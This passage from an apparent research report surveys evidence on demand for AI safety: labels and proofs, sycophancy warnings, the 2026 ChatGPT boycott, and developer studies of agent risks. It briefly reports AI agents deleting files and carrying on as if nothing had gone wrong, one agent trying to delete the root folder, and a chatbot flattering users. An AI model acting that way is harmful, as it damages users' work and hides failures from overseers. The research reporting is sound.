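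An AI's purpose can affect demand more than its price or privacy. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) asked 1,989 people in the US about five uses: administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Purpose had the largest influence on interest, which was highest for the practical uses and lowest for romance. Making the service free raised interest sharply, though less so for companionship. Privacy and personalisation also affected interest, but the way people interacted with the AI did not. A privacy promise might therefore help a supplier of study assistants compete with a similar rival, but it probably won't make people want an AI partner if they don't already.

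Ash and colleagues also found that respondents thought other people were more interested in these services than they were, especially for unpopular uses. The researchers attribute this to stigma, which leads people to understate their own interest. Hypothetical answers can therefore be too low as well as too high.

### Certificates, proofs and warnings

Everyone in the Data-Dollars experiment knew what the label did, but buyers of real products often have to work out what a certificate means. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in a German online sample to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much an adviser should invest for them.

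Participants met one of four advisers. Three were versions of "FinBot", an AI system that invests on a client's behalf. The first came with no information about its quality. The second had a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. The third had been formally verified, which means a mathematical proof showed that it had a certain property. The fourth adviser was a certified human.

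Ordinary testing covers a limited number of cases, and the system may still fail in a case that nobody tried. Formal verification covers every possible input. It could prove, for example, that the system will never recommend a high-risk portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk. (It can't prove that the investments will make money.)

Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 for the FinBot without any assurance, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the verified one. The results for investment were less tidy:

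| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | €62,500 |

People invested significantly more with the human adviser than with the three FinBots taken together. The amounts they invested with each FinBot did not differ significantly, either in a test of averages or in a second test suited to such uneven data. Tausch and colleagues see the higher median for the verified FinBot as a hint that a proof may change behaviour without changing what people say about trust, but their tests do not support this, and the verified FinBot also had the largest share of people who invested nothing.

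The proof did make people feel that they understood FinBot better, although that feeling may be mistaken. News about returns had a much larger effect. The researchers told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10 percent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 percent a year. They attributed both results partly to the market. Even so, participants rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. Returns are a poor measure of quality, since a badly designed system can do well in a rising market. A supplier who pays for a proof may also get less credit for it than a rival gets for returns that were due to luck.

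The money was imaginary and each participant saw only one adviser, so the study cannot show whether someone comparing a verified FinBot with an unverified one would choose the verified one.

Interviews help explain why an accurate label might fail. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, a prototype label modelled on the European Union's energy labels. It used colours to grade an image-recognition model on qualities such as accuracy, energy use and robustness. The interviewees liked its simplicity, and one compared using it to shopping for a washing machine. But they misread parts of it. One person thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely made things up, when it meant that the model coped with manipulated images.

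The label also influenced what people considered important. When interviewees first described what they needed from AI, they talked mostly about the quality of its results. Once they saw the label, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy. A label can therefore direct demand toward whatever its designers include, much like the badge in the earlier example.

Interviewees also disagreed about who should issue such labels. Many wanted a central, official or independent body but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about bias, for instance that someone might bribe the authority or game the ratings. One preferred to test models himself, which is sensible for an expert, but most buyers can't do that.

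A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly reduced trust and made people less likely to want to use it again. But the warning did not reliably make them less convinced that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

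Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users may evaluate the chatbot more critically and still be swayed by the feeling that it understands them, which the warnings did not reduce. A seller that adds such warnings could have fewer returning customers, while those who return get little protection.

Labels seem to work best when buyers can compare products on something they understand and will soon feel the benefit. The market experiment in *When Life Gives You AI*, where accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems, met these conditions. The robo-adviser study used an unfamiliar guarantee and involved no rival product or real money, so its null result is weak evidence about professional buyers who compare suppliers and have the resources to study a proof. Tausch and colleagues also expect verification to matter more to such buyers.

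### Why opinion polls suggest stronger demand

People express much stronger support for safety when they have no price to consider. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71 percent of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, the certificate made no detectable difference.

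When a survey asks whether people would pay more for "responsible AI" without naming a product or an amount, respondents can each imagine the protection they care about most, and saying yes makes them look responsible. If the survey instead asks them to choose between two plans, one of which costs $10 more, they have to decide whether the added protection is worth $10 to them.

Whether a choice is hypothetical may matter less than whether it includes a specific trade-off. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which asked people to value improvements in AI answers in dollars, cites research in experimental economics that found no major difference between hypothetical valuations and those backed by real money. If this holds for AI safety, a well-designed hypothetical choice could be a reasonable guide to what people would pay, but the finding doesn't support relying on polls that never mention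 a price.

Supporting a rule is also different from offering to pay. A voter can sincerely want the government to require off switches for very powerful AI systems and still choose the cheapest chatbot. An off switch would protect everyone, including people who had paid nothing towards it, and one customer's subscription would hardly affect whether a company built one. Purchases will therefore understate how much people care about risks like this, although polls may still overstate what they would pay.

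### The risks without a price

Experiments have mostly measured what people will pay for privacy and accuracy. On accuracy, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used the same bidding method as the Data-Dollars study to find out what people would pay to use an AI tool on a task that earned them 50 cents if they succeeded. A person who is willing to pay 25 cents, and cares only about the expected payoff, must think she has at least an even chance of success with the tool. Her bid therefore shows how much she expects the tool to help, whatever she says about trusting it.

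No comparable experiment appears to exist on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or on AI catastrophe more generally. The experiments described here also don't measure what people would pay to reduce misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to plan an attack. Such experiments would be difficult to design because researchers can't stage a catastrophe the way they can take 30 coins from a participant after a leak, and because most of the harm from misuse falls on people other than the buyer.

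*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* calculates what avoiding a catastrophe ought to be worth, starting from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers use as the value of one life. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person (0.01 × $10 million), more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it. The paper compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

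*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gets even larger figures from a model in which a benevolent planner, deciding for everyone, would give up 70 percent or more of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Adding a risk that people cannot correct the AI usually raises the amount. These calculations rest on assumptions about the value of life and the size of the risk, and they don't measure actual payments. They are arguments about how much society should spend, a question a chatbot customer may never have considered.

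A milder form of control, in which a person approves what an AI agent does, would be much easier to price. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an agent might do for them, from booking travel to helping someone in emotional distress. Many were happy for the agent to do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say. Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much they would pay for each task, as a single purchase or a monthly subscription. A conjoint experiment could go further and measure how much more people would pay for an agent that asks for approval before it spends money or sends a message than for an otherwise identical agent that doesn't.

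## The ChatGPT boycott of early 2026

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US military, and the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app surged. These users were acting in a real market on a worry of their own, whereas in the priced experiments researchers had chosen the risk and set the price.

### From a donation to the Pentagon

The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, began before the military deal. Its organisers said in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower-support group Psst.org, that a political donation had prompted it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. In mid-February, QuitGPT promised on its website to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives stopped all donations to Trump, Republicans and a technology-industry political fund. It also objected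 that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The campaign claimed 1.2 million participants before the military deal, according to *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, which he called incompatible with democratic values. He also ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person, because he thought current AI was too unreliable for them.

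Trump responded the next day by ordering federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would label the company a "supply-chain risk", a term usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his own agreement with the Pentagon, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

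OpenAI published part of the contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it would not allow mass domestic surveillance or let its technology direct autonomous weapons, but the clause on weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The company argued that its other safeguards covered other cases, because the models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety software and with its own staff involved. QuitGPT told its followers that OpenAI had agreed to "killer robots and mass surveillance", as Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*.

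On 2 March, OpenAI announced additions to the contract that prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. This addressed a loophole Amodei had described that lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The weapons clause did not change. Altman admitted the same day that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

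### What the app figures measure

The most widely repeated number comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent between Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9 percent over the previous month.

A rise of 295 percent means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but Lee does not give the number of uninstalls, so the percentage doesn't show what share of users deleted the app. If the app had 100 million US users and 2,000 of them normally deleted it each day, the rise would mean 5,900 extra uninstalls, or about 0.006 percent of users. If 100,000 normally deleted it each day, the rise would mean 295,000 extra uninstalls, or about 0.3 percent of users.

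Uninstalls stayed high for more than a day, averaging three times their usual level from 28 February to 3 March. But someone who deletes the app may still have an account and a paid subscription, may still use the website, and may reinstall the app a week later.

ChatGPT usage changed much less. Daily US users fell 13 percent on that Saturday, though part of the drop was probably due to the weekend. Lee puts the fall from the previous week at 2 percent. Daily users worldwide rose 3 percent on Monday 2 March.

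Claude reached first place in the US App Store on 28 February. The chart ranks apps by how fast people are downloading them, so a small service can overtake a large one that most interested people already have. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent one day and 51 percent the next, roughly doubling in two days, while Appfigures puts the second rise at 88 percent. The firms also disagree on when Claude's daily US downloads first passed ChatGPT's. Appfigures says it was that Saturday, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash*, and Sensor Tower says it was the Monday.

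QuitGPT's own totals are harder to interpret. The campaign claimed 1.5 million participants at the start of March and 2.5 million within days. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the second figure included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, so it could count someone who shared a post and kept using ChatGPT. The campaign said it estimated participation from website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", according to the technology site TechRounder.

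### Other reasons for Claude's rise

Claude was already climbing. It ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January, according to Lee, and it gained only the last twenty or so places after 22 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a different path, with Claude at 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February and in the top ten ever since. Both accounts have most of the climb happening before Amodei's refusal. (The last places are probably the hardest to gain, though, because the apps at the top have far more downloads.)

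The advertisements mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic also released a new model, Claude 4.6, in February, and its programming tool, Claude Code, was becoming popular. The New Consumer (2026) reported US card data showing that spending on Claude began to rise around the end of 2025. Similarweb, which tracks apps and websites, estimated that Claude's US downloads in the week of the dispute were about 20 times their January level. It warned that political concerns might not be the only cause.

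These explanations account well for Claude's growth over several months, but much less well for what happened to ChatGPT on one Saturday. A popular advertisement three weeks earlier does not explain why people would delete a competitor's app, or give it a bad review, the morning after a military contract. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775 percent that day, and five-star reviews fell by half over the weekend. The dispute very probably caused the burst of uninstalls and some of Claude's new downloads, which would have been enough to lift an app already near the top into first place.

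Gemini's US downloads rose 9 percent over the same two days, compared with a usual 2 percent, although Google had no part in the dispute. Some of the people who downloaded it may have been boycotters, since QuitGPT recommended Gemini as an alternative. Others may just have seen chatbots in the news.

### After March

By 31 May, ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had fallen to 46.4 percent, from more than half at the start of the year. Gemini had 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent, according to Sensor Tower figures in Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026). ChatGPT's share could fall without users leaving, because the market was growing quickly. Its monthly users were up 62 percent from a year earlier, while Claude's were up 640 percent from a much smaller base.

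Gemini was also gaining, and a boycott over military work doesn't explain that well because Google had a Defense Department contract too. A more ordinary explanation is that Google began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search at the start of 2026, as Lisa (2026) describes in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*.

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from October, provides the best evidence on paying customers. It tracks subscriptions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using US card payments from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid at least one of the four. Two months after the dispute began, 2.4 percent paid OpenAI and 0.5 percent paid Anthropic.

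Most new subscribers do not stay for a year. Kitson (2026), in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, gives approximate figures from the study for the share still paying:

| Time since subscribing | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | 40% |
| 1 year | 45% | 30% |

Google kept just over 20 percent of its subscribers for a year. The data end in April 2026, so the one-year figures cover only people who subscribed by April 2025. Most of their cancellations must have come before the military deal, so the figures show how often customers leave when there is no boycott.

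The organisers claimed to have caused more than 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org did not verify. If 2.4 percent of roughly 270 million American adults pay OpenAI, it has about 6.5 million US subscribers. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed a panel of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Among those who did not also pay for Claude, 80.4 percent were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. (Retention is higher here than in the table because the panel included long-standing customers, and YipitData may have missed some cancellations.) At that rate, about 1.3 million subscribers leave in six months, or 50,000 a week. Even if all 200,000 claimed cancellations were American, they would equal about four weeks of normal departures, which would be noticeable in a single month but easy to miss over a year.

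Product quality and price had clearer effects. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, the share of its rival's customers who switched to it rose by about 25 percent. A 10 percent price increase reduced demand by 46 percent. Egan and colleagues conclude that people care much more about having an AI service than about which company provides it.

Customers with little loyalty can easily join a boycott, but a company that gains them from a rival's scandal may soon lose them to another company's new model. Whether the people who chose Claude in March are unusually loyal will not be clear for at least a year. The card records will not identify them in any case because, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, a payment does not reveal why the customer chose a service. The study also leaves out free users, who could join the boycott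 without cancelling anything.

### What the boycotters were asking for

After the military deal, QuitGPT kept its demand about donations and added another, that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Neither demand concerns how ChatGPT behaves. The boycotters judged OpenAI by its conduct and its customers. Those are separate from whether a model is reliable or controllable, since a more reliable model could make mass surveillance easier, and a company with no military customers could still release a model that nobody can control.

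Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that language models make too many mistakes to control any weapon, and that relying on them would kill civilians and the military's own troops. Her objection would apply to Claude as much as to ChatGPT, and she blamed Anthropic for having exaggerated its technology's abilities for years.

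There is a good case that the boycott was still a demand for safety. AI could do serious harm through mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the campaign asked for specific limits on both. Customers cannot inspect a model's safety, but they can reasonably judge a company by how it behaves when a powerful client wants a safeguard removed, because a company that gives way once may do so again. In VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, one of the campaign's best-known supporters, made a similar argument, accusing OpenAI of trying to avoid quality requirements and safety nets.

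OpenAI also strengthened its contract within three days. The boycott probably contributed, but it was not the only pressure, and the organisers also credit OpenAI's employees. It helped that the public could see the demand and that OpenAI could meet it by changing a few sentences.

One argument that politics drove the boycott is its timing. QuitGPT had a million participants, by its own count, while its conditions for ending the boycott concerned only donations. *Quit ChatGPT* (Bregman, 2026), a newspaper article, told readers that their subscriptions were "bankrolling authoritarianism". The campaign's recommendation of Gemini, despite Google's military contract, also fits this reading. In June the campaign was still attacking OpenAI's "power, influence and political clout", in the words of Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

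About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March. Their motives included these two and several others. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a climate worker who worried about the water and electricity that data centres use, a retired teacher who said he hated billionaires, and a software engineer who objected to the government punishing Anthropic for turning down a contract. David Krueger, a computer science professor, warned that AI could kill everyone. Some protesters knew the contract in detail, while others had seen only a headline or two.

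Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the military for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and Amodei wanted to continue. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical. Yet many people seem to have believed that Anthropic had refused to work with the military, and even Lee wrote of Claude's "refusal to partner" with the Pentagon. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, a US official said that OpenAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected. The companies differed over how firmly to fix two limits in a contract. That difference mattered, but it was much narrower than a disagreement over whether to supply the military at all.

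The timing suggests that the military deal turned a mainly political campaign into one that also expressed demand for safety, at least for a few days. It is unclear how strong that demand was, because a person could delete ChatGPT, download Claude for free and get a product about as good. The boycott shows only what people will do about a company's conduct when they give up almost nothing by acting.

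## How developers of AI agents rank the risks of their own products

Developers can see how a product works, unlike the people who deleted ChatGPT, who had to judge OpenAI from the outside. Developers also choose many of a product's safeguards before anyone buys it, so their beliefs about risk affect customers who never hear about those choices. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues published a study of 35 IBM developers building AI agents for work such as customer support, banking and IT.

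### The ranking exercise

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about one product. They chose the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight, which included privacy, reliability and accountability. Each principle came with several risks specific to agents, and the developers rated how relevant these were to their product.

In an interview of about an hour, each developer first recalled recent team discussions of risks under each principle. They then ranked five risks, which the researchers had drawn at random from those the developer had rated relevant, and explained the order. Ranking forces people to put something last, but the five risks differed from person to person, so the 35 rankings do not form a single list.

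Finally, each developer drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk that their team had tried to reduce. The risk, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, goes in the centre. Its causes, such as a vague request, go on the left, along with controls meant to stop them from leading to the risk, such as asking the user to confirm. The consequences, such as lost work, go on the right, along with controls that limit the damage, such as a backup. The diagram shows both how team members think the harm would happen and what the team has done about it.

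### Mistakes and attackers

The developers raised ten main risks:

| Risk | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of confidential or personal data | 14 |
| Attacks on connected tools and data, or damage to them | 10 |
| The agent breaking its own rules | 8 |
| Behaviour that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for what the agent does | 8 |
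| Errors that build up across the system | 7 |
| Delays that build up across the system | 4 |
| Unauthorised use | 3 |

Inaccuracy is a bigger problem for an agent than for an ordinary chatbot because an agent can build on its own mistakes. Suppose each step of a task has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance of getting ten steps right in a row is then:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

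At 99 percent per step, it would be about 0.90. An agent that detects and corrects its errors will do better. One developer set a minimum performance of 80 percent for an IT agent, believing that anything lower would do more harm than good.

Developers wanted to trace an agent's actions because errors they can't reproduce are hard to fix, and because clients in regulated industries want a record of every step. The findings of *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or exposed files, support the case for such a record. In 68 percent of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

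Developers worried about accidents involving connected tools as well as attacks. A cybersecurity team caught one IT agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains every other folder on a machine.

Public records of past incidents suggest that developers are right to take ordinary mistakes seriously. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker. In those cases, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that used the same database as the live website. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a broader collection, is more evenly split, with 87 harmful failures that involved no attacker and 92 harmful attacks.

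Kumar and colleagues warn against treating such totals as failure rates, because they include only disclosed events. A company may also never notice that an attacker has copied its data. The totals are therefore weak evidence that attacks deserve a lower rank.

### Business success as a filter

When explaining their rankings, 14 of the 35 developers talked about whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task. Thirteen considered whether it would put users off, 12 considered how serious a failure would be once the product was in use, and 11 considered whether it would break regulations. Nine considered whether it mattered to clients or to current business plans.

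The developers treated a risk as important if it could make the product fail, though they didn't state this as a rule. Lee and colleagues call this an implicit model of business success. One developer ranked leaks to outside tools highly because clients always worried about sharing ID numbers. Another gave low priority to attackers exploiting users' trust in the agent because that problem came much later on the product's road map.

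The developers also ranked a risk lower if they thought it was already under control, because they trusted the underlying model or had safeguards in place, and higher if nobody knew how to fix it. This is sensible but a little surprising, since the teams were short of time and might have preferred to start with the easy problems.

Lee and colleagues report that developers put product and business risks ahead of wider harms such as job losses and threats to users' privacy, but the evidence on job losses is thinner than this suggests. Only three developers chose the principle that covered human, social and environmental wellbeing, and job losses were among the five risks for just one of them. That developer, who worked on a customer-support agent, seems to have ranked job losses fourth. The other 34 never compared job losses with other risks. Job losses were evidently not a leading concern,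 but the exercise cannot show how the developers would have ranked them.

The study's appendix lists each developer's five risks in what appears to be ranked order. Sixteen developers included a leak of confidential information, and 13 of them put it first. This doesn't necessarily show concern for privacy, because the category combines company secrets with personal details, and a leak of either could lose a client. The developers paid less attention to how much personal data an agent needs to act for someone, even if the data never leaks.

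The business filter works best for harms that the company itself bears. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safeguard costs 20 and prevents 100 worth of harm. If half of that harm would fall on the company, through fines and lost clients, the safeguard saves it 50 and is worth adding. If only a tenth would, the safeguard saves it 10, and a team that thinks only about the product will leave the safeguard out. A team can therefore assess its own product's prospects correctly and still neglect a serious harm to other people.

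Job losses are an extreme case because they are close to what the client is paying for. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents in a wide range of industries. Of those whose agents were in use or on trial, 72 percent said they built them partly to reduce hours of human work.

A developer of a single customer-support agent can do little about AI's effect on employment, so it may be reasonable to leave that issue to others, provided someone takes it up. IBM had an AI Ethics Board at the time, but Lee and colleagues did not assess how well it covered the risks of agents.

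### Safer agents that do less

Developers often knew about a risk and still did little to reduce it. The most common obstacle was engineering effort, which 22 of the 35 developers mentioned. Safeguards made complicated systems more complicated and needed updating as new attacks appeared.

Fifteen developers said ownership was unclear or limited, often because another team had built the part at fault. One team had to work around a vulnerability in a tool because the tool's owners did not consider fixing it a priority. Twelve developers said safeguards could make the agent perform worse. These developers were aware of the risks but had reasons not to act.

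An agent is useful because it can act alone, use many tools, adapt to surprises and pursue broad goals. Lee and colleagues found throughout the interviews that many safeguards limit these abilities, which helps explain the loss of performance. Fifteen developers restricted how far the agent could adapt, for instance by fixing its actions or responses in advance. Eight limited its use of tools, seven had a person approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier tasks. One team turned its adaptable agent into a predefined workflow.

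The earlier arithmetic shows why a team might accept these limits. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, a person who checks its work after five steps has a 77 percent chance of finding no mistakes, compared with 36 percent after 20 steps. But checking every five steps interrupts that person four times as often as checking every 20.

*READY or Not* (2026) measures how much supervision an agent needs. Two systems performed almost equally well on their own, but to reach 76 percent reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 percent and the other 29.6 percent. So a buyer who knows only how well an agent works alone can't tell how much staff time it will need. People also get tired of giving approval and may stop reading what they approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes users as caught between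 this fatigue and agents that nobody controls.

This tension is weaker for some safeguards than for others. Keeping backups and recording the agent's actions barely restrict it, though both take time and money. The IBM developers also used automatic checks on the agent's work, but these often rely on another language model, which can make mistakes too. Seventeen of the 35 worried that such controls were inconsistent.

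### How far the IBM results apply

All 35 developers worked for IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, so clients and regulators may matter more there than at a start-up with a consumer app. The developers had also volunteered, and all had experience dealing with agents' risks, so they were probably more aware of those risks than most developers.

The interviewer and two other researchers, all IBM employees at the time, coded the transcripts. They developed their categories in discussion with researchers outside the company, which helps guard against bias in the analysis but could not affect what developers were willing to tell a colleague. A developer who thought their product would put people out of work may have preferred not to mention it.

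Evidence from other companies supports the emphasis on reliability. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38 percent of practitioners named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in developing agents, while 17 percent named compliance and 3 percent named governance. In the study's interviews, teams also put quality ahead of security.

The other companies limited their agents too. Of the deployed agents in the survey, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 16 of the 20 teams interviewed used structured workflows rather than letting the agent plan freely. These findings make it unlikely that the tension between safety and autonomy is unique to IBM. They are not fully independent of the IBM study, however, because some of the researchers work at IBM and participants were recruited partly through the researchers' own networks.

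As with chatbot users, privacy seems more important to developers when they are asked about it directly. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents, and 81 percent about security and data privacy. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, as a development team with limited time may have to.

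### Building on someone else's model

Many developers adapt models trained by others to their own software. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 18 of these downstream developers, 16 of whom gave useful answers, and surveyed 86 more. They then compared the developers' concerns with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

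The interviewers asked about "AI safety", and the developers took this to mean faults in their own software, such as invented answers, privacy leaks and biased output. When someone brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence replacing humans, the interviewer returned to technical failures. The study therefore shows what the developers thought of first, but not how seriously they took those larger risks.

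Thirteen of the 16 developers mentioned harmful, biased or inappropriate output, and eight each mentioned data leaks and unreliability. In the survey, every concern averaged more than 4 out of 5 for importance. These developers were aware of many risks, but such similar scores give little indication of which they would deal with first.

Half of the incidents (50.3 percent) involved unreliable models, and 30.9 percent involved people using software irresponsibly or for something it was not designed to do, such as firing employees solely on an AI system's decision. (An incident could fall into more than one category.) Yet survey respondents rated irresponsible use as their least important concern. The business filter may partly explain this, since a developer can blame the customer for this kind of failure.

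Data leaks from the model made up only 2.1 percent of incidents in the database, although the respondents rated them among the most important concerns. This does not prove that developers worry too much about leaks, because leaks rarely become public. The database also includes accidents with self-driving cars, which have little in common with most of the software these developers built.

Most developers tested their software for failures, but fewer looked into a model before choosing it. Fourteen of the 16 described testing, which ranged from trying a few questions to combining automatic scores with human review. Five described looking into a model's risks when preparing a project, and three looked into the data behind the model. In the survey, collecting users' feedback about failures was the least common practice, and 12.8 percent of respondents never did it.

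These are the developers' own accounts, but *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examines 157 open-source agent projects directly and finds a similar unevenness. Quality checks were common but often did not cover everything the agent did.

Half of the 16 interviewees relied on a supplier's reputation. One noted that many people choose Meta's models, and saw little need to think further about the ethical side. This folk theory about suppliers relies on brand names, one of Akerlof's remedies for hidden quality. A well-known company has a reputation to lose, but that reputation doesn't show whether its model suits a particular use, such as recognising the speech of children with rural accents, which one interviewee was working on.

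Suppliers often gave the developers little other information. Poor documentation tied with staff shortages as the biggest challenge in the survey, at 4.26 out of 5. The developers lacked complete records of which failures a supplier had tested for, and the test results that did exist often covered tasks unlike their own. Research has also found information missing from published model cards, the short documents in which suppliers describe their models. In the survey, 87 percent of respondents agreed that it was hard to understand how models reach their outputs, so they could not easily fill the gaps by examining the models themselves.

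### What developers ask for

Developers want tools that help them test and steer AI. Ten of the IBM developers had trouble assessing risks, sometimes because nobody could say for certain which answers were correct, or because a client had supplied too few examples. One said that developers "desperately need" better control over what agents do. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 85 percent agreed that a lack of suitable benchmarks was a problem, and one interviewee wanted a dashboard that would reveal failures before users complained.

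Research may not be meeting developers' needs. Wang, Li and Tian analysed 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in use and 26 security plug-ins. They found that researchers pay little attention to the safeguards practitioners use and favour others that go unused.

Developers want suppliers to provide clearer records of how a model can fail and tests that resemble the developers' own work. They also want limits on what suppliers do with data, and some have written these limits into contracts. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed handled medical records, and its agreement with the model provider ruled out training on them. A contract term like this is stronger evidence of demand than a survey answer, though a developer may still find it hard to check that the supplier complies.

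Developers need clearer rules from their employers and enough people to follow them. Nine of the IBM developers said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established guidance or expertise. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 83 percent agreed that a shortage of staff was a challenge, and 79 percent agreed that interpreting policies was. One interviewee's company banned "untrusted" software libraries without clearly defining the term, so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. Another interviewee, at a large company, had to encrypt data before moving it, while a small team had only a verbal agreement to keep devices with sensitive data in the office.

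More staff and better tests would help most with the risks that developers already rank highly. To draw attention to wider harms, Lee and colleagues suggest software that prompts developers to consider them, and stories about the people a product could affect. They expect the stories to work only if managers treat reducing risk as seriously as commercial goals.

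## How programmers judge the safety of code written by AI

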